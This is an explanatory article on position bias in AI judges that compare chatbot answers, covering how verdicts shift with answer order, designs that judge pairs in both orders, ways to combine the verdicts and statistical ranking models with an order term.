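Shi and colleagues found little sign that longer answers increase position bias. They tested whether the length of the question, the answers or the whole prompt helped to predict a judge's consistency and its lean towards one position. Only the length of the answers helped, and it improved only the prediction of the lean, minimally. This result concerns the effect of order, not a preference for longer answers.

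The judge and the task were much better predictors. In the hard set from Feng and colleagues, GPT-5-Chat was inconsistent on 29% of pairs in mathematics but 57% in precise instruction-following. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 21% and 59%. This is possibly because two answers to a mathematics problem can differ clearly, with one right and the other wrong, even when the same model wrote both.

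Difficulty affects judges differently. Claude 3 Haiku was more inconsistent on the hard set overall, but in mathematics its inconsistency fell from 37% on the easy set to 29% on the hard one.

The direction of the bias can also change with the task. In Shi and colleagues' results, Gemini 1.0 Pro clearly favoured the second slot on MT-Bench but slightly favoured the first on DevBench. GPT-4 was almost neutral on MT-Bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was neutral, but on DevBench GPT-4 favoured the first slot and Claude favoured the second. The benchmarks differed in which models were compared and whether ties were allowed, so the subject matter may not be the only cause.

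GPT-5.4 strongly favoured the first slot in Mazur's story comparisons but was close to neutral on overall preference in Ai and colleagues' advertising study. Mazur also used GPT-5.4's high reasoning setting, whereas Ai and colleagues told their judges not to reason step by step. Mistral Large 3 favoured the second slot in both studies, although most of Mazur's other judges favoured the first.

Low position bias in one model is weak evidence of low bias in another from the same developer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little bias on news summaries, while the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest rate of changed verdicts in the advertising study. Because the material differed, these results do not show that the larger model is worse.

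Position bias may depend on the overall quality of the answers as well as the gap in quality between them. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) tested how language models choose between job applicants' résumés and between colours. The models favoured the first option when all the options were of high quality, and later ones when quality was lower. If judges of chatbot answers behave the same way, the two biases could cancel out and leave almost no net bias across a set of prompts with both strong and weak answers. An organiser could check for this by measuring position bias separately for strong and weak answers.

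For these reasons, a published score can help narrow the choice of judge, but it can't replace a trial on the organiser's own material. The trial should use answers about as close in quality as those in the real comparison, with the same question and the same rule on ties. If the organiser tests the judge on easy pairs and then uses it to separate two leading models, the trial will probably underestimate the bias.

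### How people compare

There is less evidence on position bias in people, partly because it is hard to ask one person to judge the same pair twice. The advertising study by Ai and colleagues offers one of the more direct comparisons with recent AI judges. It showed people the same pairs side by side, in random order. Excluding ties, people chose the version on the left 50.8% of the time when the advertisement was labelled and 50.9% when it was not. When AI judges gave an overall preference, the share choosing the version shown first ranged from 35% to 59%.

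Individual leans in opposite directions could still produce an average this close to 50%. The left-hand share varied between people with a standard deviation of five to six percentage points, but each person judged only about 49 pairs, so chance could account for much of that spread. The study can't show how often a person would have changed their verdict after a swap, because each pair had only one human judge in each labelling condition.

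HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier collection of human comparisons, shows a larger difference of 5.1% between the two slots. This may partly reflect uneven sampling of the models, since a slot that contained better answers more often would win more often even with unbiased judges.

Feng and colleagues swapped the order for human judges, but they showed the two orders to different people from a group of 20 graduate students. The verdicts differed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. These rates are close to the AI judges' averages on the easy set and somewhat lower on the hard set. However, the human rates also include differences of opinion between people, while each AI judge's rate compares the same model's verdicts in both orders.

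Mazur thinks people are less affected by order than AI judges, and cites survey research on the order of answer options, but his benchmark doesn't test this by having people judge the same stories. From the evidence so far, people seem to have a smaller net lean towards one slot than many AI judges do, but little research has measured how often a person's verdict depends on order.

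## How to judge in both orders and combine the verdicts

An organiser can always show the same model's response first, choose the order at random for each prompt, or have the judge compare every pair in both orders. The earlier example of models X and Y shows how much the results can differ. When the judge saw all 200 prompts in both orders, X won twice on 90 and Y won twice on 50. The verdicts conflicted on the other 60, where the judge chose whichever response came first on 45 prompts and whichever came second on 15.

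### One fixed order, a random order or both

X wins 67.5% of the comparisons if it always appears first and 52.5% if it always appears second, an average of 60% over both orders. Adding prompts narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the position bias. With 200 prompts and X always first, the 95% confidence interval already excludes that average, running from 61% to 74%.

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes two extreme assumptions about a judge that has seen only one order. After a swap, the judge would either prefer the same answers, so order has no effect, or prefer the same positions, so only order matters. Verdicts from a single order cannot show where a judge lies between these extremes.

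Choosing the order at random takes no more judgments than using a fixed order. The slot still affects individual verdicts, but it helps X on about half of the prompts and Y on the rest, so X's expected win rate is 60%. The program has to record each order and translate the verdict back from slot to model, as the sample code in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) does. If it skipped the translation, it would credit X with every win by the first slot and report a win rate of 57.5%, which is close enough to 60% that the mistake would be easy to miss.

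Tossing a coin for each prompt can also produce an uneven split, which matters if the judge is strongly biased. When ChatGPT judged its own answers against Vicuna's, for example, Vicuna hardly ever won from the first slot. If a coin had put Vicuna first on 49 of the 80 questions, its expected share of wins would have been about 34%, compared with 42.5% for an even split. A split at least this uneven happens about 6% of the time. The organiser can avoid this by putting X first on exactly half of the prompts and choosing at random which half. Arize, which makes evaluation software, derives the random seed from the inputs, so a rerun shows each pair in the same order.

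Judging every pair in both orders takes 400 verdicts instead of 200. X's win rate is again 60%, but each model has now appeared in both positions on every prompt, and the organiser also learns how many pairs received conflicting verdicts.

Neutral labels such as "Assistant A" should stay in place when the answers swap positions. If the labels move with the answers, the swap won't cancel a judge's preference for a label. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports such a preference in Claude-v1. With the usual labels, Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of pairs. With the assistants renamed, it favoured the first on 11% and the second on 29%.

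### Ways to combine the two verdicts

The same 400 verdicts can produce quite different headline figures:

| Rule | Result for X | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Count a conflict as a tie | 60% | Win rate over all 200 prompts |
| Average the two verdicts | 60% | Win rate over all 200 prompts |
| Discard conflicts | 64.3% | Win rate over the 140 prompts without a conflict |
| Require a win in both orders | 45% (Y: 25%) | Share of all prompts that each model wins twice |

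Zheng and colleagues use the first rule, which they call the conservative approach. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. LlamaIndex's *Pairwise Evaluator* software does the same by default. When the judge must always name a winner, this rule gives the same win rate as averaging, because a tie counts as half a win and each model wins one of the two verdicts in a conflicting pair.

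The first two rules differ when the judge reports scores or probabilities. Suppose it gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 40% when X comes second. The winner changes, so the first rule records a tie. The average is 65%, which reflects the judge's stronger preference for X in one order than for Y in the other. Wang and colleagues average the scores and declare the answer with the higher average the winner. Declaring a winner is useful if the organiser needs one for each prompt. For an overall win rate, averaging the probabilities directly is better, because declaring winners first counts a 51% preference as much as a 99% one. Neither rule restores the lead that an unbiased judge would have given X, since averaging tends to shrink margins.

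Discarding conflicts changes the estimate from how often X wins over all the prompts (60%) to how often it wins on prompts where the judge prefers the same answer in both orders (64.3%). Conflicts are most common when the answers are close in quality, so discarding them removes many of the prompts on which the models are hardest to separate and makes the leader look further ahead.

The size of this effect depends on the share of conflicting pairs, c, because discarding conflicts divides a model's lead over 50% by 1 − c. In the example, the lead of 10 points becomes 10 / 0.7, or 14.3 points. With the same initial lead, X's win rate after discarding would be 61.1% if only 10% of pairs conflicted and 75% if 60% did. Two judges could therefore produce the same average result but very different win rates once conflicts are discarded. Leaderboards have the same problem, because discarding would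 remove a different set of prompts for each pair of models.

Discarding conflicting verdicts barely changes the evidence that X is ahead at all. X's lead is about 3.5 standard errors either way, because discarding them increases both the lead and its standard error. An organiser who discards conflicts should report how many there were.

Requiring a win in both orders suits decisions where a false win would be harmful, such as replacing a model that already works well. The resulting 45% should be compared with Y's 25%, because neither model won the remaining 30% of prompts. Readers who compare it with 50% could easily mistake it for a defeat.

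If the judge can declare ties, the organiser also needs a rule for pairs with a win in one order and a tie in the other. In the earlier example with ties, this happened on 25 of the 60 conflicting pairs. Suppose X won 20 of these and Y won 5. Zheng and colleagues' rule makes all 60 pairs ties, so X stays at 60%. If a win and a tie count as a win, X gets 63.8%. Averaging counts them as three-quarters of a win and gives X 61.9%.

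In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) tested how much this choice matters. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers in both orders on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Yorke counted a slight preference in one order and a tie in the other as a win. When Yorke reran the identical comparison, the outcome changed between win, tie and loss on 21.2% of prompts. Counting the mixed cases as ties reduced this only to 19.3%, so most of the instability had other causes.

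### How certain the win rate is

The two verdicts on a prompt concern the same two answers, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The organiser should first combine them into one score for each prompt and then measure how much these scores vary. In the example, X scores 1 on 90 prompts, one half on 60 and 0 on 50. The mean is 0.6, and the variance is

(90 × 1² + 60 × 0.5² + 50 × 0²) / 200 − 0.6² = 0.165

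The standard error of the mean is √(0.165 / 200), or 0.0287. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, so X's win rate is 60% plus or minus about 5.6 percentage points.

Treating the 400 verdicts as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 0.0245, and a margin of error of 4.8 points. This margin is too narrow because the second verdict on each prompt partly repeats the first. The judge's two verdicts favour the same model on 70% of prompts, whereas two unrelated verdicts with these win rates would do so on about 51%.

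When the judge must always name a winner, the variance has a simple form. If w is the win rate and c the share of conflicting pairs, the variance of the prompt scores is

w(1 − w) − c/4

Here this is 0.24 − 0.075, again 0.165. The mistake is worst for the most consistent judges, because if no pairs conflicted, the second verdict would add no information and the correct margin would be 6.8 points, the same as for 200 single verdicts.

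For more complicated scores, the organiser can use a bootstrap. A program randomly draws as many prompts as the original set contains, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the win rate. It does this thousands of times to see how much the result varies. Each time the program draws a prompt, it has to include all the verdicts on that prompt, as in Yorke's analysis. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), the original Arena-Hard paper, describes resampling comparisons. If a program draws a prompt's two comparisons separately, its interval will be too narrow, for the same reason as the 4.8 points.

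The margin covers the choice of prompts and random variation in the verdicts, but not biases that remain after the swap, such as a preference for long answers.

### When a swap is worth its cost

A judge call that gets a second verdict on an old prompt could instead get a first verdict on a new one. The table assumes that new prompts resemble the old ones and that the judge behaves the same way on them.

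| Design | Prompts | Verdicts | Expected win rate for X | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 200 | 200 | 67.5% | 6.5 points |
| Random order | 200 | 200 | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Both orders | 200 | 400 | 60% | 5.6 points |
| Random order | 400 | 400 | 60% | 4.8 points |

If suitable prompts are plentiful, 400 verdicts usually give a more precise win rate when they come from 400 prompts, each judged once in a random order, than from 200 prompts judged in both orders. By the variance formula, judging in both orders is more precise for the same number of verdicts only if c is greater than 2w(1 − w). For X's win rate of 60%, the verdicts would have to conflict on more than 48% of pairs. Some recent judges reach that level on nearly identical answers, but most comparisons have fewer conflicts.

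However, someone has to write or select each new prompt, and both models have to answer it, whereas a swap reuses existing answers. In the example, swapping is better value when a new prompt and its two answers together cost more than 1.2 times as much as a verdict. The cost is likely to be that high if specialists write the prompts or the models produce long answers.

Many organisers have a fixed set of prompts, such as a benchmark or a limited sample of customer questions. For them, judging each pair in both orders reduces the margin of error from 6.8 points to 5.6, the same reduction they would get from adding about 90 prompts judged once each.

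Asking the judge again in the same order would help much less. If, as assumed earlier, 4% of verdicts change on repetition, a second verdict in the same order reduces the margin only from 6.8 points to 6.6. Real judges can be about this consistent on repetition. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had two judges compare Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash-Lite on 80 Arena-Hard prompts, ten times in each order. With the order fixed, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about 3% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 6% to 8%.

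The organiser can also judge every prompt once with the responses in random order, and a random sample of prompts in both orders. The sample shows how often the two verdicts conflict and which slot the judge favours when they do, without doubling the number of judgements. If conflicts are common, the organiser can then judge the remaining prompts in the opposite order too.

### Three or more answers

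A judge that sees several answers at once can rank them or choose the best. Three answers have six possible orders, four have 24 and five have 120, so judging every order soon takes a lot of compute. Rotating the answers requires only as many orders as there are answers. For answers A, B and C, the orders are ABC, BCA and CAB, which put each answer in each slot once.

The organiser can then average each answer's rank or count how often the judge chose it. A judge that always chose the first slot would pick each answer once, producing a three-way tie, just as conflicting verdicts on a pair produce a tie. Each prompt still counts as one observation in the uncertainty calculation, however many orders the judge sees.

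Judging eight answers takes eight requests with rotation, but 56 if the judge compares all 28 pairs in both orders. Each rotation request is longer, though, and judges tend to be less consistent when they see more answers at once.

Rotation also fails to balance which answer follows which. In the three orders above, B comes immediately after A twice, while A never comes immediately after B. This matters if the judge's opinion of one answer affects how it treats the next. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found such an effect when three AI judges accepted or rejected 30 research proposals, one after another, in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

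A Williams square is a set of orders in which each answer appears once in each slot and immediately follows every other answer exactly once. For four answers, one such set is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. A single square can achieve this balance for any even number of answers. With three answers, using all six orders also balances slots and neighbours.

A Williams square seems to improve only slightly on random shuffling. Li and Ding fitted statistical models to real judges' behaviour and used them to simulate choosing the best of six items. With a judge modelled on Claude Haiku 4.5, which treated the first item very differently from the rest, a Williams square raised the chance of finding the best item by one to three percentage points. With one modelled on Gemini, it made no detectable difference. The advantage also shrinks in longer lists, because the first slot affects a smaller share of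 the verdicts.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports a similar result for the order in which a marking scheme lists its possible scores. Judges agreed with human marks almost equally well with balanced and random orders, and a fixed order was clearly worse only for strongly biased judges. About three orders gave most of the improvement. A few random orders are probably adequate for answers too if rotation is inconvenient, but the organiser should not use the same order throughout.

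### What four benchmarks do

The chatbot benchmarks MT-Bench and Arena-Hard show the judge each pair of responses in both orders, as does JudgeBench, which tests the judges themselves. AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, shows each pair in one order, chosen at random.

| Benchmark | Size | Order | How it uses the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Both | A win requires the same preference twice; a conflict is a tie |
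| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions | One, at random | Averages the judge's preferences |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | Both | Enters all 1,000 verdicts into a Bradley-Terry model |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | Both | The judge must favour the correct answer overall |

Zheng and colleagues, who created MT-Bench, also considered randomising the order of the answers. They call this approach more aggressive and note that it can work at a large scale. This fits the calculations above, since chance is unlikely to even out much over 80 questions. MT-Bench also has a mode that grades each answer separately, so there is no order to choose.

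AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so it can more safely rely on chance to balance the order of the answers. Its documentation lists a standard error of 1.6 points for Vicuna-13B's win rate of 70.4%, which is about what 805 independent verdicts would give. Version 2.0 replaced plain wins and losses with the probability the judge assigns to each answer.

AlpacaEval's main correction since then has been for length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model that estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It has terms for the AI model being judged, answer length and instruction difficulty, but none for answer order, so the benchmark still relies on randomisation to handle position bias. The length correction raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98.

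Arena-Hard's judge chooses from five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. According to Yorke, version 2.0 still judges every pair in both orders, and its scoring counts a strong preference as three wins, a slight preference as one win and a tie as half a win. Conflicting verdicts therefore don't always produce a tie. For example, if the judge strongly prefers X in one order and slightly prefers Y in the other, X receives three wins and Y receives one. The official settings now use Gemini 2.5 as the judge and adjust for style, but Yorke describes no change to judging in both orders.

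*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model and shows the judge the pair in both orders. It counts the judge as right if the judge picks the correct answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie once. Conflicting picks or two ties count as an error. Averaging the two verdicts would instead give half credit for conflicting picks or two ties, and three-quarters for one correct pick and one tie.

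The rule also makes the score from guessing depend on whether the judge can declare ties. Without ties, guessing scores 25%, as with consistent accuracy. A judge that chose at random between the first answer, the second and a tie would score 33%, because one correct verdict and one tie also count as correct. Scores for judges that can and cannot declare ties are therefore not strictly comparable.

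### Does calling a conflict a tie improve anything?

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, object to judging each pair in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict. They argue that this doubles the time, ignores the underlying bias and does not make the judge more reliable. They call it a compromise and prefer to train the judge on examples with the answers swapped.

They are right about the judge, whose position consistency in the example is 70% however the organiser handles the conflicts, and which still has no clear preference on 60 prompts. But the swap does improve the comparison. With X always first, the result is 7.5 points too high relative to the average over both orders, and the swap removes that error. A random order would also remove it, without doubling the number of judgements, so the second verdict adds only greater precision and a count of the conflicts.

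Wang and colleagues tested whether judging in both orders is better than judging in one when the number of evaluations is the same. They asked the judge for six evaluations of each pair, either all in one order or three in each, and compared the result with the majority verdict of three people. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 60.9% of the time with one order and 62.5% with both, while ChatGPT agreed 55.6% and 58.7% of the time. Both judges did better with both orders, but on 80 questions the differences amount to only one to three verdicts, so this is weak evidence.

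Judging each pair a second time may also take little extra time or money. Zhu and colleagues report that their smallest judge can process 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight GPUs, so a second pass would take about three more minutes. Li, Chiang and colleagues put the cost of testing a model on Arena-Hard at $20, including both orders. Doubling the number of verdicts is a much more serious objection when the judges are expensive or are human specialists.

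An organiser who uses a commercial model as the judge usually cannot retrain it on swapped examples. A judge trained this way still needs a swap test to show whether the training worked, and Zhu and colleagues use one to measure consistency.

Their objection is strongest when individual verdicts matter. In Yorke's study, which already used both orders, rerunning the comparison moved the overall score by only about one point because the changes largely cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. That much change is acceptable for a win rate but not for deciding which of two particular answers is better. A developer making preference data has the same difficulty, because a tie doesn't provide a preferred answer. Discarding conflicting verdicts is more defensible there than in a win rate, although it leaves the next model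 fewer close choices to learn from.

Conflicting verdicts can also help identify which questions people should judge. Wang and colleagues measured how divided the six verdicts on each question were, and sent the most divided 20% to three people. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, while the cost rose from about $6 to $23. Part of this gain was guaranteed, because the same majority supplied both the new verdicts and the reference. But the selection did pick out questions that GPT-4 got wrong more often. The increase implies that it had been wrong on 9 of the 16 questions sent to people, compared with 21 of the other 64.

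## What averaging leaves uncorrected, and how to rank models with an order term

Judging in both orders stops a judge's preference for a slot from favouring one model over the other. But when a judge often chooses by slot, fewer of its verdicts depend on quality, and the better model's averaged win rate moves closer to 50%. *OSCAR* calculates the size of this loss. It also shows that a strongly biased judge can seem unable to tell good answers from bad ones even when it can.

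### How averaging shrinks a lead

The calculation starts with a simple model of a judge. Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by a quality gap q. The judge's sensitivity, s, is how strongly its preference responds to that gap. The order term, t, is its preference for the first slot, and is negative if it favours the second. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the judge picks X are

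s × q + t, when X is first

s × q − t, when X is second

If the answers are equally good, q is zero and only the order term remains. The judge's net preference for the first slot, D, is then the share of verdicts the first slot wins minus the share the second wins. A judge with D = 0.8 picks the first slot 90% of the time and the second 10%. Those are odds of nine to one, so t is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

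Suppose X is better by a gap of 1 and the judge's sensitivity is also 1. An unbiased judge would pick X 73% of the time. With the biased judge, X's odds are multiplied by nine when it is first and divided by nine when it is second. X then wins about 96% of the time when first and 23% when second, which averages to 60%.

The right answer, X, still wins on average, but its lead over 50% has fallen from 23 percentage points to 10. The effects of the two slots don't cancel out because X already wins 73% of the time, so the first slot can add only 23 percentage points, while the second takes away 50. On the chess-style rating scale that Arena uses, the gap between the answers would appear as 68 points instead of 174.

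For answers of nearly equal quality, the loss has a simple formula. A small rise in the log-odds increases a probability p by p(1 − p) times the rise. An unbiased judge starts at p = 0.5, where this factor is 0.25. The judge with D = 0.8 starts at 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, and the factor is 0.09 in both. Its averaged verdicts therefore respond only 0.09 / 0.25, or 36%, as strongly to quality. For any D, the two starting probabilities are (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. Their product is (1 − D²)/4, and dividing by the unbiased judge's 1/4 gives

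measured sensitivity ≈ s × (1 − D²)

The loss is smaller when the gap is larger. In the example, with a gap of 1, the averaged win rate implies a sensitivity of 0.39 instead of 0.36.

| D | First slot's wins between equal answers | Sensitivity left near equal quality | Averaged win rate if an unbiased judge would give 73.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 99% | 72.9% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 91% | 71.4% |
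| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 68.3% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 36% | 59.6% |
| 0.95 | 97.5% | 10% | 52.8% |

Because the formula squares D, mild bias does little harm. An organiser can estimate D from an order swap, using only the pairs where the two verdicts conflict. If the judge picks the first slot in both orders on F pairs and the second slot in both orders on S pairs, the model above gives t = ½ ln(F/S). In the earlier example with 200 prompts, F was 45 and S was 15, so t is 0.55 and D is 0.27. The judge keeps about 93% of its sensitivity, and correcting for the loss would raise X's win rate from 60% to just under 61%.

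In that example, the first slot's net lead over all the verdicts was only 0.15, which understates D because it includes pairs where one answer was clearly better and order made no difference. The estimate from conflicting pairs is also rough. It assumes that the judge's two verdicts on a pair are independent given the answers' quality and order, which doesn't fit well with a judge that nearly always repeats itself.

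### Tests on real judges

*OSCAR* tests the formula on existing verdicts from AI judges. In-House, the largest of its four datasets, has 18 judges, 45 models and 990 questions. The researchers estimated the models' scores and each judge's order term from 594 of the questions. They then kept those scores fixed and used 198 other questions to estimate each judge's sensitivity twice, once without the order term and once with it. If the theory is right, the first estimate divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

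| Judge | D | Sensitivity without order term | Sensitivity with order term | Ratio | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.79 | 0.289 | 0.610 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.71 | 0.356 | 0.672 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.353 | 0.415 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.26 | 1.035 | 1.067 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-chat | −0.06 | 0.646 | 0.642 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

Sensitivity rose for 14 of the 15 judges with a usable ratio, although the increase was statistically clear for only six. The observed and predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. Much of that correlation comes from Gemma and Llama 4 Scout, the only two of the 15 with a D above 0.5 or below −0.5. For most of the others, both ratios were close to 1, and the median difference between them was about 1.5%.

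The three most biased judges, each with a D of at least 0.9, had no usable ratio because their estimated sensitivity was zero in one of the two fits. The test therefore doesn't cover the cases where the loss should be greatest. One of them, a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama 70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, so there is almost nothing from which to estimate how it responds to quality.

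Averaging each pair's two verdicts before fitting the ranking model didn't remove the problem. The median judge kept 93% of the sensitivity it had under a model with an order term, so the loss was small for a typical judge in this group, but Gemma kept 71% and Llama 4 Scout 54%.

### Judges that look weaker than they are

The loss matters more when an organiser combines several judges. Some ranking models estimate each judge's sensitivity and give more sensitive judges more influence, and an organiser may drop the least sensitive ones. If the model has no order term, a judge can lose influence or be dropped because of position bias, even if it recognises quality well.

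In *OSCAR*, adding an order term changed which three judges had the lowest sensitivity on three of the four datasets. On UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI verdicts, the term showed that Mixtral-8x7B was a better judge than it had looked. Its estimated sensitivity rose from 0.014 to 0.604, and it moved from 19th to 15th of 20 judges. But on In-House, its sensitivity was zero even with the order term, and it was one of the three judges without a usable ratio.

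Nobody knows the true sensitivity of a real judge, so the researchers also simulated five judges whose sensitivities they set. With 10,000 verdicts, the typical error in estimated sensitivity was 0.19 without any bias terms and 0.05 with an order term.

It still makes sense to rely less on a heavily biased judge because, when quality is nearly equal, each of its verdicts contains only 1 − D² times as much information about quality as an unbiased judge's. At D = 0.8, an organiser needs about 2.8 times as many verdicts to measure the quality gap as precisely. An order term corrects the estimated size of the gap but doesn't replace the missing information, so the corrected gap has a wider margin of error. Dropping such a judge may save money, but its low measured sensitivity doesn't prove that it judges badly.

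### Better predictions and a new first place

*OSCAR* also tests how well each ranking model predicts verdicts on prompts it was not fitted to. It uses log loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the verdicts that occur. Always predicting 50% scores 0.693. Adding an order term reduced log loss by 14% to 23% across the four datasets, more than adding a term for answer length or for a judge's preference for its own model family. On In-House, the order term reduced log loss from 0.623 to 0.482, and adding the other two terms lowered it only to 0.481.

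These results show that the order effects are large and stable enough to predict new verdicts, but not that the ranking is more accurate, because predicting a biased judge's choices is different from finding the better model. A comparison with human votes gives more direct evidence of accuracy. On MT-Bench, the researchers ranked six models from AI verdicts and compared the result with 1,689 human votes on the same answers. Without an order term, claude-v1 came first and GPT-4 second. Adding the term put GPT-4 first and made the order of all six models match the human ranking.

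This changes only one adjacent pair among six models, and the order term reduced log loss on the human votes by only about 1.5%. Shrinkage may not be the main cause of the change. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) fitted a similar model to MT-Bench and found that claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. Its estimate of position bias favoured the second slot, although the 95% interval included zero. If the verdicts in *OSCAR* have the same imbalance, claude-v1 may have gained wins from its slot, which a balanced order would have prevented.

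*OSCAR* proves that when each judge sees each pair equally often in both orders, a small order effect shifts the fitted scores only in proportion to its square. When the order is unbalanced, the shift can be proportional to the effect itself, and collecting more data doesn't remove it. In *OSCAR*'s main simulation, the longer answer usually came first. The 95% confidence intervals of a model without bias terms contained the true win probability 55% of the time with 1,000 verdicts but only 36% with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

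### The order term since Davidson and Beaver

Statisticians met this problem long before AI judges existed. In a taste test, people may prefer a sample because they try it first, and a sports team is more likely to win at home. Davidson and Beaver added this advantage to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977. As Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, present it, a competitor of strength A who goes first beats one of strength B with probability

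cA / (cA + B)

The number c multiplies the odds of whoever goes first, and c = 1 means no advantage. It would be 9 for the judge with D = 0.8. On the log scale that most leaderboards use, the multiplication becomes an addition. If a and b are the models' scores and model A is in the first slot, the log-odds that A wins are

a − b + t

where t is the logarithm of c. According to *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021), one advantage of the multiplicative form is that the order effect doesn't depend on the competitors' abilities.

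Katoch and colleagues point out that ordinary logistic regression software can fit such a model. Each comparison becomes one row, with 1 in the column for the model in the first slot, −1 in the column for the model in the second, and an outcome that records whether the first slot won. The intercept is the order term. The software sets it so that the expected number of first-slot wins equals the number observed.

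With several judges, each one needs its own order term. Gemma favoured the first slot and Llama 4 Scout the second, so a single shared term would describe neither. If the judges also differ in sensitivity, the log-odds for judge j become

sⱼ × (a − b) + tⱼ

Here the sensitivities multiply the scores, and both are unknown, so the analyst needs a general optimisation program instead of ordinary logistic regression.

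Counting a tie as half a win is the simplest way to include ties. Butler and Whelan say this can work well for estimating strengths but is less suitable for estimating probabilities. On all four datasets in *OSCAR*, a model with a separate tie parameter predicted new verdicts slightly better than an otherwise identical model that counted ties as half a win.

A more serious limitation, noted in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), is that the order term stays the same however good the competitors are. This may not suit AI judges, since the position that models favoured in *Fragile Preferences* changed with the quality of the options. A single order term would average these opposite biases. An organiser who finds such a pattern can fit separate order terms for strong and weak answers.

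### DIAL and BayesJudge

Two recent methods rely on the order term having opposite signs in the two orders. Half the sum of the two log-odds gives the effect of quality, and half the difference gives the order term. In the example with D = 0.8, the log-odds that X wins are about 3.2 when it is first and −1.2 when it is second. Half their sum is 1, which is the true gap, and half their difference is 2.2. Averaging log-odds therefore recovers the true gap, while averaging probabilities shrinks it.

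An organiser can't do this for one pair with two plain verdicts, because a single win or loss has no finite log-odds. A statistical model has to combine evidence from many comparisons.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate set of model scores and an order term for each judge. It sets the order terms aside, looks for a pattern that the judges' scores share, and uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust that pattern towards human preferences. To test the method, Cai, Fan and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks, with the responses shown in both orders.

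One stress test used five order-sensitive judges and kept nearly all the verdicts in a single order, with only 5% swapped. A pooled ranking that ignored both order and the judges' identities became much worse at predicting human votes. Adding eight artificial judges that chose purely by slot made the pooled ranking worse still and also harmed a version of DIAL without order terms, while the versions with order terms remained stable. The test was deliberately harsh, and an organiser who balances the order should expect a smaller benefit from order terms.

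*BayesJudge* combines the order term with estimates of how ambiguous each pair is and what kinds of mistake each human rater makes, which it updates as new verdicts arrive. In a simulation with 1,000 comparisons, the estimated order term was 1.40 for a judge designed to favour the first slot and 0.01 for an unbiased one. When the researchers fixed the order term at zero, the average probability the model gave to new labels fell by about 40%. Ignoring the human raters' mistakes reduced it by only about 3%.

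Correcting for order doesn't settle whose preferences the ranking should follow. On a set of news summaries, BayesJudge correctly predicted 65.3% of experts' labels but only 42.3% of crowdworkers'. A version without the AI judge's verdicts reached 43.7% for experts and 68.9% for crowdworkers. The AI judge's verdicts moved the estimates towards the experts' view of quality, even with the order term.

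### What the data must contain

To fit an order term, the organiser needs to know which model was in which slot, which judge gave the verdict and which slot won. Records that contain only "X beat Y" are not enough, and a file that lists every winner first won't work either because it doesn't preserve the original slots.

The order also has to vary so that its effect can be told apart from differences in quality, and comparing many models doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an organiser compares 20 models with one baseline and always puts the baseline second. An order term of 0.5 would have the same effect on the verdicts as a baseline that was 0.5 weaker. The 20 models could still be ranked correctly against each other, because each had the same advantage, but the gap between them and the baseline would be unknown.

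Cai and colleagues prove exactly when the order term can be separated from model quality. If the comparisons link all the models, directly or through others, showing a single pair in both orders is enough in principle. Some designs work without any swaps. For example, suppose A comes first against B, B first against C, and C first against A. The three quality gaps, a − b, b − c and c − a, add up to zero, so the sum of the three log-odds is three times the order term.

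Such a design depends on the Bradley-Terry model being right, but real judges may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A for reasons unrelated to order. Swapping is safer because it compares the same two answers in both orders. One swapped pair would give a very imprecise estimate, so an organiser needs enough swaps to produce a good number of conflicts for each judge.

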